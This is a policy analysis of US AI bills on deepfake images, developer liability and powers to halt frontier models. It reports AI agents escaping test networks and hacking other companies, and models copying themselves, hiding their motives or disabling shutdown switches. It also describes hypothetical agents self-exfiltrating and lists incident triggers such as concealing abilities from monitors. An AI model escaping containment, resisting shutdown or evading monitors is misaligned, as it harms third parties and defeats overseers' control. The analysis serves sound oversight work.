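The Senate Commerce Committee approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act on the same day as Cantwell's bill, in a block of minor measures. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not, and it lapsed in January 2025 like the others. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it within weeks. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent in February, the House passed it 409–2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

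The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It had several advantages over the bills on testing. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them came to Washington to ask for it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Cruz had just replaced Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee. Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the act without a new agency. Some civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal rule to censor lawful speech, but no senator objected.

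No victims advocate for a standards bill, and members of Congress face no consequences for blocking one. The sponsors of this one waited almost 14 months to reintroduce it.

Similarly, in January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of real people on a large scale, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Senators already knew the text because they had passed an earlier version in 2024. The bill was still before the House at the start of February. An incident can push a prepared bill through one chamber quickly, but the bill still needs support in the other.

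### Warner's SAFE AI Act

Warner's SAFE AI Act, which he announced on 21 July 2026, applies NIST testing to the same kind of harm. Its full name is the Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act, and it is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act that Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined in November.

The bill would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying AI models. It would bar federal agencies from buying systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls, and let survivors sue when someone uses their likeness to make abuse material.

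The purchasing ban is the most interesting part for frontier policy because it would put commercial pressure on any company that wants government contracts, without a licensing system. Congress could use the same method for other risks, for example by requiring agencies to buy only models that NIST had tested for dangerous cyber abilities. The ban would put no pressure on companies that don't want federal contracts. The bill also covers only sexual images, so it would not address a break-in by AI agents or a model helping someone build a weapon.

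### Whether a markup makes a bill ready

A markup is useful because lawyers finish the text, members find out who objects, and sponsors can trade changes for votes before a crisis. This work can still help in the next Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 and became law less than five months later, so a lapse need not delay a bill for long if its sponsors are determined.

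But committees can also avoid hard questions, so a unanimous vote may partly reflect what members agreed not to discuss. In June 2026, Obernolte offered amendments to raise the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on expert staff, then withdrew both. He said the right figures would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a data center bill if she offered an amendment to it. Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate.

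The two chambers have also not agreed on one text. S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 give the center different names, and the Senate bill includes testbeds, prizes and datasets that H.R. 9363 does not. These differences look easy to settle, but the chambers must settle them before the president can sign a bill.

The House does pass simple bills. In February 2026 it easily passed one that would have NIST write AI guidance for small businesses (FedScoop, *NIST bill for small business AI assistance passes House*). But none of the Science Committee's AI bills from June had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said then that the pieces of his package could be combined into a single bill eligible for a vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained that he had not seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet".

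The bigger problem is that members may no longer want what the committees approved. Cantwell sponsored voluntary standards in February 2026, but her October framework calls for binding ones, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups. An aide told Roll Call that enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties. The aide also said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside firms might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape.

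Supporters of the milder bills can fairly answer that Cantwell's plan also needs NIST to write good standards, so Congress would lose nothing by giving the center a legal basis first. That is a good reason to pass S. 3952 or H.R. 9363 in ordinary times. After a serious incident, however, Congress might pass one of them, claim to have dealt with the problem and leave developers with no new obligations. Members who want stronger rules could guard against this by attaching the center to a bill that contains them, as the Great American AI Act draft did, but the whole package would then face the objections that the center alone has avoided.

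## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

Several members of Congress have proposed letting people harmed by an AI system sue the companies behind it. Developers could choose whether to test their models, but they would pay if someone got hurt. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, like cars or medicines. The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend federal hacking law to companies that build or run AI agents. The CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft, would make it easier to sue the developers of agents.

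### The case for using the courts

A liability law can take effect on the day the president signs it, because existing courts and attorneys general can enforce it without a new office, new rules or licensed auditors. The FRONTIER Act's first safety plans, by comparison, would be due a year after enactment. A short bill also gives opponents fewer details to fight over in a crisis.

A liability law also wouldn't require Congress to predict what will go wrong next. A testing program needs a list of dangers, and the next incident may not be on it. Under liability, the developer decides in advance which safeguards are worth buying, and if an accident happens, a court decides whether the company was careful enough.

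Hawley calls the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". At a Senate hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026, he predicted that liability would make AI companies "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

Even officials who oppose new regulation favor liability for AI harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. A new bill is therefore worth passing only if existing law falls short. Eastland reports that some legal experts think it may, partly because few precedents settle how careful a developer must be or how it shares liability with a customer who runs the agent.

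### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced S. 2937, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It covers far more than frontier models because it defines an AI system as almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including spam filters and chatbots. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them.

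**Who could sue.** Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer or a deployer (anyone who uses or operates the system) in federal court. Companies are not on the list. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because the findings mention harm to businesses and one section heading mentions "harm to business or consumer". Even so, a court would probably read "individual" to mean a human being.

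**What they would have to prove.** A claimant would have to show that one of these things probably caused the harm:

- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, which includes training and testing it;
- the developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it;
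- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

The developer would be strictly liable for a dangerous defect, meaning it would have to pay however careful it had been. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether this test also applies to strict liability.

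These suits would be easier to win if Congress also passed a safety law like the FRONTIER Act, because breaking a safety law would count as a defect. Obeying one would help a developer's defense but would not decide the case.

**Defenses.** A developer would not have to warn about risks it could not have foreseen or risks obvious to an ordinary user, though the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a minor. It would not be strictly liable if a deployer's unauthorized changes were the only cause of the harm. A deployer would usually be liable only if it had made such changes or intentionally misused the system. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause.

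Claimants could recover damages for physical injury, property damage, emotional distress, and financial or reputational loss, with no cap. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but the bill sets no amount.

Developers could not use contracts to escape any of this liability. That matters to business customers because one large AI provider's updated terms make them "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

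The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026. The committee can move AI bills when it wants to. On 30 April it unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using AI companions (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*).

At least one other Republican, Blackburn, favors the AI LEAD Act's approach to liability. Her Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, contains very similar rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

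### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. When an AI agent breaks into a server on its own, there may be no person who intended the break-in.

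The bill tries to close this gap by making both operators and developers of AI agents liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Murphy says the heads of AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

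If MeriTalk has paraphrased the operator test closely, the test is oddly worded because it applies recklessness to software. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, so the term describes a person. Hawley's article in the Washington Post correctly applied it to users who deploy agents recklessly.

The developer test is also looser than the one Hawley first outlined, which would have let prosecutors charge companies that knew what their agents could do. A company can have "reason to know" something and still miss it through carelessness, which is a weak standard for sending someone to prison. Congress could keep this test for civil suits and require actual knowledge for prosecutions.

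A developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable or that it had no reason to expect hacking. Private victims would presumably claim damages under the existing law's civil provision. No committee is known to have voted on the bill. Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 as S. 5051, is a separate bill.

### The CLAIM Act

Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes it as focused on harm caused by AI agents.

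Trahan's draft has no bill number or committee referral, and she can still change the terms that matter most to a victim, such as the level of fault to prove, the defenses and the damages. She could also add it to the FRONTIER Act, which gives victims no right to sue a developer for breaking the act's rules.

### A break-in during a test

Suppose Alder, a company that stores records for medical clinics, finds an AI agent on its servers. Another company, Birch, was testing the agent on hacking problems before release. Birch meant to keep it inside a closed network, but the agent got out, found one of Alder's passwords online and copied patients' records. Alder spends $600,000 on repairs and loses $2 million in business.

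**Existing law.** Alder's loss is well above the $5,000 minimum in the hacking law, but Alder would also have to show that Birch acted intentionally. The law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, so Birch could not simply blame the agent, but that would not prove intent. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose in a paper for a Stanford center that courts weigh factors such as how persistently a system pursued its goal, though no court has to use their test.

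Negligence looks more promising. Alder would have to show that Birch owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the loss. Alder might recover the repair costs more easily than the lost business, because many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. Product liability is a poor fit for this case because Birch had not sold the agent to anyone.

**AI LEAD Act.** Alder probably could not sue in its own name. Its patients could, for example for emotional distress. An attorney general could also sue, though the bill mentions damages only "on behalf of individuals". Both would have difficulty with strict liability and the alternative-design test, which assess the system "at the time of sale or distribution", because Birch had not yet sold or distributed it. Their best argument would be that Birch ran its test so carelessly that the design was manifestly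 unreasonable.

The **AI Agent Accountability Act** fits the case much better. Birch both built and ran the agent, so Alder could try either test. Birch clearly had reason to know that the agent might be able to hack, since it was testing for that ability. The dispute would be over safeguards. Alder would argue that a careful company would have cut the test network off from the internet and monitored the agent, and Birch would reply that its precautions were normal for the industry.

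**CLAIM Act.** Alder would benefit if the final text lets companies sue and covers agents that a developer has not yet released.

| Law or bill | Who could sue Birch | What they would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hacking law | Alder | Intentional access; $5,000 in losses | Nobody intended the break-in |
| Negligence | Alder | Careless precautions that caused the loss | Limits on financial losses |
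| AI LEAD Act | Patients, attorneys general | Careless or defective design | Birch had not released the agent |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Attorneys general, and probably Alder | Reason to expect hacking; no reasonable safeguards | What counts as reasonable |
| CLAIM Act | People harmed by agents | Open until Trahan introduces a bill | The draft may change |

### Whether liability comes too late

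Courts award damages after the harm is done, and no award would make up for thousands of deaths. Supporters of liability answer that the fear of paying damages influences how much a company spends on safety beforehand. Courts can also issue orders before anyone is hurt. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Tulfo and Liu, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). It wants a court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Dickinson Wright. Such an order is hard to get because a judge would have to decide a technical question that Congress has avoided.

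Liability is a weaker deterrent while nobody knows what the courts will require, and finding out takes years. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide in 2024. A federal court let her product liability claims go ahead in 2025, and she agreed to settle in January 2026. Because the case settled, there was no verdict from which other developers could learn how careful they have to be. A liability law could therefore take effect quickly after an incident and still take a long time to change what companies do.

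New laws usually apply only to what happens after they pass, so a liability law might do nothing for victims of the incident that prompted it. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this problem by covering any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says this could raise due process and fairness problems. The concern is reasonable, but courts have often upheld retroactive civil laws when Congress made clear that it intended this. Congress could not make the criminal parts of the AI Agent Accountability Act retroactive, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time.

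### Tracing an agent and sharing the blame

Once a suit begins, a court can order an AI company to hand over its logs, but the victim first has to know whose agent did the damage. In the RubyGems attack of May 2026, independent researchers only later found signs that the agents were OpenAI's, Dickinson Wright notes, and OpenAI says it is still investigating. A duty to report incidents, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help victims identify the company, as long as they learned what the reports contained.

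Even when it is clear whose AI agent caused the harm, several companies may share responsibility. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, suggests tracing harm through the choices people made about the system's objective, training, deployment, instructions and later monitoring, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. A court could use this as a checklist but would still have to decide how much each company owes.

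The AI LEAD Act is unclear about how much a victim can collect from each company when a developer and a deployer are both at fault. It makes them "jointly and severally liable", which normally lets a victim collect the whole sum from either, but then limits each company's liability to the portion of the harm it caused.

### Damage beyond a company's means

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger entirely, even though the safeguard would prevent far more damage than it cost.

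Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. If the law required the developer to carry $20 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year. It could charge far less with the safeguard in place, so the developer would save money by spending the $10 million. But insurers have little history for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and some might refuse to offer cover. The AI LEAD Act does not require insurance.

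The AI LEAD Act would let victims collect from the deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That would help people with ordinary losses, but it could ruin a small business that had only used the product as intended. The business could seek repayment from the developer, but would recover little if the developer had no money left. For the largest disasters, Congress would need to combine liability with insurance or rules that prevent the harm.

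### Opposition

Some conservatives object to the principle itself. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making carmakers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars, and warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in the race with China. The comparison works when a person uses an agent to hack, but not when the agent breaks in without instructions, as in the Alder example, because then no one corresponds to the robber.

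The worry about China, which Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst raised at Hawley's September hearing, is harder to dismiss. Companies might hold back useful products if they cannot predict what a jury will decide. A clearer legal standard than existing law provides would reduce that problem.

The bills' sponsors face difficult politics. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). The administration's enthusiasm for existing liability law may make a new statute harder to pass, because opponents can argue that courts should first have a chance to apply it.

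## Power to halt a model: shutdown switches, emergency orders and bans

Liability may make a company more careful, but a lawsuit is too slow to stop a model that is already causing damage. Several members of Congress want someone to have the power to halt a model, but they disagree about who. Kennedy would leave the decision to the developer. Lieu and Obernolte would each give it to a different cabinet secretary. Sanders and Casar would ban the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them.

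The executive branch already has some power of its own, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### A switch that the company holds

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is the simplest proposal. Anews reports that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a way to shut it down, and the company would decide when to use it. Kennedy is especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and might escape effective human control.

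The best argument for leaving the switch with the developer is speed. Its engineers can see what a model is doing and could stop it within minutes, while an official would need evidence, legal advice and a signature. Leaving the switch with the developer would also prevent officials from using it as a political weapon. The duty should cost little for companies that run their models on their own servers.

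But the company would lose revenue and alarm customers every hour the model was off, so executives would be tempted to wait for more information, and Kennedy would let them. A company also has to know that its own model is to blame, and OpenAI admitted responsibility only five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

The switch might also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a capable model may know that people can turn it off, and could resist by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. It adds that models have already tried all three. An external switch that cuts off power or network access is harder to defeat than a command that the model has to obey, so a good law would specify an external switch.

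Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. He could easily resolve most of Rand Paul's worry about search engines and medical software by using a compute threshold, as most of the other bills do.

### An order from Homeland Security

Lieu and Moran also want companies to have a switch, but they would let the government order its use. The text of H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

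The bill covers a system based on the cost of the computing power used to develop it, rather than the number of operations. That cost must exceed $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because computing gets cheaper, a training run of a given size could drop out of coverage after a few years. Homeland Security could correct for this when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

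Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop a system from producing output;
- cut off all its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky;
- shut the system down.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, compared with 72 hours for a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act. The homeland security secretary could issue an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

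- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

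The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary could suspend some accounts and not others. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

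In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Lieu argues that the need is urgent because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies without authorization. The example suits his bill because a closed-weight model normally runs only on computers that the developer owns or rents, so a shutdown order can reach every copy.

The bill would also let the government act before anyone is hurt, because three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any damage. A careful regulator would want to act when a system hides from its monitors, even if it has done no harm yet.

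The bill is less clear about people who misuse a model. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack, the chatbot would be following its user's instructions, so Homeland Security would have to argue that the developer never intended the user's goal, or wait until ten people had died.

### An emergency order from Commerce

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model when the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would not have to wait for an incident, and could halt development and internal use as well as public release. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels, or could allow the model to run only with particular safeguards.

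The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a full technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the order took effect. The secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts.

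The developer would have 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. The department would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The secretary, or an official the secretary chose, would run the hearing, so the department would be judging its own case.

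A final order would require a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to include a technical assessment that applies them. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. The order would lapse after 90 days, but the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts for each renewal.

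**Lifting the order.** Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. A developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which would have 10 days to set a schedule. Filing suit would not suspend the order, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional.

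Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million, with each day counted as a separate violation. Anyone who willfully violated an order would face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The attorney general could also get a court to enforce the order without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

The sponsors' strongest argument is that section 8 allows early action within limits that a company can plan around. An official can act the same day, but has to give reasons, meet deadlines and let the order expire unless the danger continues.

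However, the trigger does not require the harm itself to be near. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a model that carried a small but material chance of enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack for months would qualify throughout that time. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm be likely to happen soon.

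### An order, day by day

Suppose section 8 is in force and Cedar, a frontier developer, finds on 1 March that a model it uses only internally has tried to copy itself onto customers' servers. Cedar reports the loss of control on 3 March, within its 72-hour deadline. The commerce secretary consults the under secretary and decides there is no time to give notice.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
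| 4 March | The secretary serves a provisional order. Cedar may run the model only on disconnected machines, to investigate what went wrong. |
| 7 March | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 9 March | Cedar applies for a hearing. It could have waited until 14 March. |
| 6 April | After the hearing, the secretary upholds the order, two days before the deadline. |
| 12 April | The secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would have lapsed. |
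| 13 April | Cedar sues. The court has until 23 April to set a schedule. |
| 20 April | Cedar finishes a repair and asks the secretary to lift the order. |
| 4 May | Deadline for the secretary's answer |
| 11 July | The final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it. |

Applying for a hearing shortens the provisional order. Without the application, the order could have lasted until 18 April, 45 days after service. Because the secretary decided on 6 April, the order would lapse seven days later, and the department had only that week to write the final order. Cedar still had to wait 39 days before it could ask a judge to look at the evidence.

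With an internal model like this one, Cedar might lose some research time. An order covering its main product would cost much more. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it would lose almost $2.5 billion over 45 days offline. The maximum fine for ignoring the order would be $10 million a day for each violation, or $20 million under Lieu's bill. Executives who looked only at the fines might keep the model running. The threat of prison would probably change their minds, but Lieu's bill has no criminal penalty, and the government would have to go to court to force the company to comply.

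### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 but had not formally introduced it by 16 September, according to WLRN. It would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or are capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also pause development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

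The argument for a ban is that a shutdown switch or an emergency order works only if people notice the danger in time and the system cannot stop them. A system more capable than its operators might defeat both, and people would find out only once it was too late. A ban would also make it easier for a company to hold back, since its American rivals would have to do the same.

The definition would be hard to apply. AI models already do better than most people on some tasks and worse on others, so the law would have to specify which tasks count and which people to compare them with. Without that, a prosecutor could argue that an existing model qualifies, and its developer could defend itself by pointing to anything the model does badly. The second part of the definition, which covers systems that could dominate humans, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but officials would have to predict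 that ability before a system was finished. Training computation is a much cruder measure, but officials can check it in advance.

Members who wanted the pause to continue would have an incentive to block the new agency or its funding, while those who wanted it to end would have an incentive to create a weak agency quickly.

A US ban would also bind only developers that US courts can reach. The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* reports Silicon Valley's argument that any enforced slowdown would help Chinese developers, who would not stop. That objection is weaker against a 45-day order on one model than against a permanent ban, which would probably need an agreement with China to work. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, since he has called it a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world.

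Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also planned a Human Control Over AI Act. The title could describe either a ban on fully autonomous systems or a duty to keep a person in charge, which would be very different laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill, the superintelligence ban or Hawley's safety bill to move.

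### What the executive can do without a new law

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Anthropic then cut off all its customers' access to the models, presumably because it could not quickly check each customer's nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after 19 days.

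The legal basis was therefore the government's power over exports, which does not include a general power to shut down a dangerous model. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. It is less clear whether letting someone type questions into a hosted model counts as giving them technology, and the controls ended before the courts could settle the point.

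The power is narrower than the episode makes it look. A company that could verify its users might have kept serving Americans. Export controls would also do little about a model causing harm in the United States, because Americans could still lawfully use it. Inside a company, the controls could shut out foreign employees, who might be a large part of the research staff, but would not stop American employees from running the model.

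However, export law gives a company fewer protections than section 8 would. It exempts most of the Commerce Department's export control decisions from the usual court review. No statute required Commerce to end the June controls after a fixed number of days or to hold a hearing within 30 days.

Other existing powers are even less suited to halting a model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 only to make developers report large training runs, and Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing before release, is voluntary. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a company from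 breaking an existing law, such as the one on hacking, but would first need evidence of a violation.

The administration can also influence releases without issuing an order, because a company that depends on government contracts and export licenses has good reason to delay a release when officials ask. The Logic reports that the administration has already delayed and restricted access to AI tools over security concerns, while trying to play down talk abroad that it holds an AI kill switch. Officials have a commercial reason to play down such talk, since foreign governments and companies may hesitate to rely on American models that Washington can cut off.

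Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office complained in August about unpredictable oversight. A statute that defined when officials could halt a model and required them to publish their reasons would address part of that complaint, provided that officials had to use the statute.

### Would section 8 narrow the existing powers?

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause intended to make it exclusive explicitly names the president. It covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a developer's work on a model, if the danger is a substantial part of the reason. Other laws would not authorize such an action unless they expressly mentioned section 8, and a developer could sue to block an action that broke this rule.

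Whether the clause would have stopped the June controls depends on why the department imposed them. If officials mainly feared that foreign users would soon carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack, the clause would probably have applied, and Anthropic could have gone straight to court. If they only wanted to keep a powerful tool away from foreign rivals, the clause probably would not have applied. The department could try to avoid the clause by citing national security in general terms. The words "purpose or effect" would not prevent this, because they describe what the action does to the developer. Anthropic would have had to prove that that kind of danger was a substantial part of the department's real reason.

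Perversely, this means an official who believes a disaster is close has to follow section 8, with its deadlines, hearing and written finding, while one with a vaguer worry can still use export controls, which have far fewer limits. Congress could close the gap by applying section 8 to any order that keeps a frontier model from the general public for safety or security reasons. The administration would probably resist this because it would lose a tool it has already used.

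The clause could also weaken Lieu's bill if Congress passed both. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act side by side as federal responses to the same problem. But Lieu's bill does not mention section 8. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown mainly because of a continuing catastrophic risk, the company could argue that the order was unenforceable. A single cross-reference would fix this, but Congress would need to remember to add it if it combined the bills in a hurry.

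| Answer | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | The developer's own judgment | None | Not needed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident | None | Appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | District court, after a final order |
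| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanent | Depends on the final text |
| Existing export controls | Commerce Department | Export concerns | None fixed | Very limited |

### Copies that are already out

No developer could meet Kennedy's requirement for a model whose weights are already public. If his bill covered open models, it would in practice ban Americans from selling advanced ones, which he may not intend.

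Lieu's definition mostly avoids the problem by covering companies that offer a system through a hosted service. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's open model could be covered and would then have to stop if ordered, but people running the same model on their own machines would not.

Section 8 is broader on paper, because an order would normally also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its output. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A university that had already downloaded the weights and has no connection with the developer could keep using them. So could a thief, although using stolen weights would probably break other laws. The order would still help stop the developer from publishing an improved version.

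Export controls would not help much either, because they generally do not apply to material that anyone can already download. Only the superintelligence ban would prevent leaks by stopping anyone from building the system in the first place. For models below that level, the bills that require testing or impose restrictions before release would do more than any shutdown power.

### Models that only the developer uses

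Section 8 is the clearest provision in these bills on halting a model. It explicitly covers internal use and development, so an order could have applied to the agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July. The secretary would still have to learn about the problem, probably from the developer's own incident report.

Lieu's bill is much weaker. It covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming "or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware concludes that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered it. A government lawyer could argue that testing stops being structured once the agents escape, but the bill should say so. It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, because it decides which companies are covered by the systems they offer to others. Once a company qualifies through one product, the duties seem to extend to its other covered systems, but it could dispute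 that.

Kennedy has described his bill as covering models for sale in the United States. A model used only inside a company might therefore not need a shutdown switch, even though recursive self-improvement, the danger he warns about, would probably begin inside a laboratory. Adding the word "use" to the requirement would help. The superintelligence ban covers development, so it would apply to internal models too, though inspectors would need a way to find secret projects.

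### Mistaken orders

A mistaken shutdown could hurt many people unconnected to the danger. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the worry about business continuity. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort urgent scans, and the government switches the model off overnight because of a flaw that only affects hacking. The hospital might have no staff ready to sort the scans by hand.

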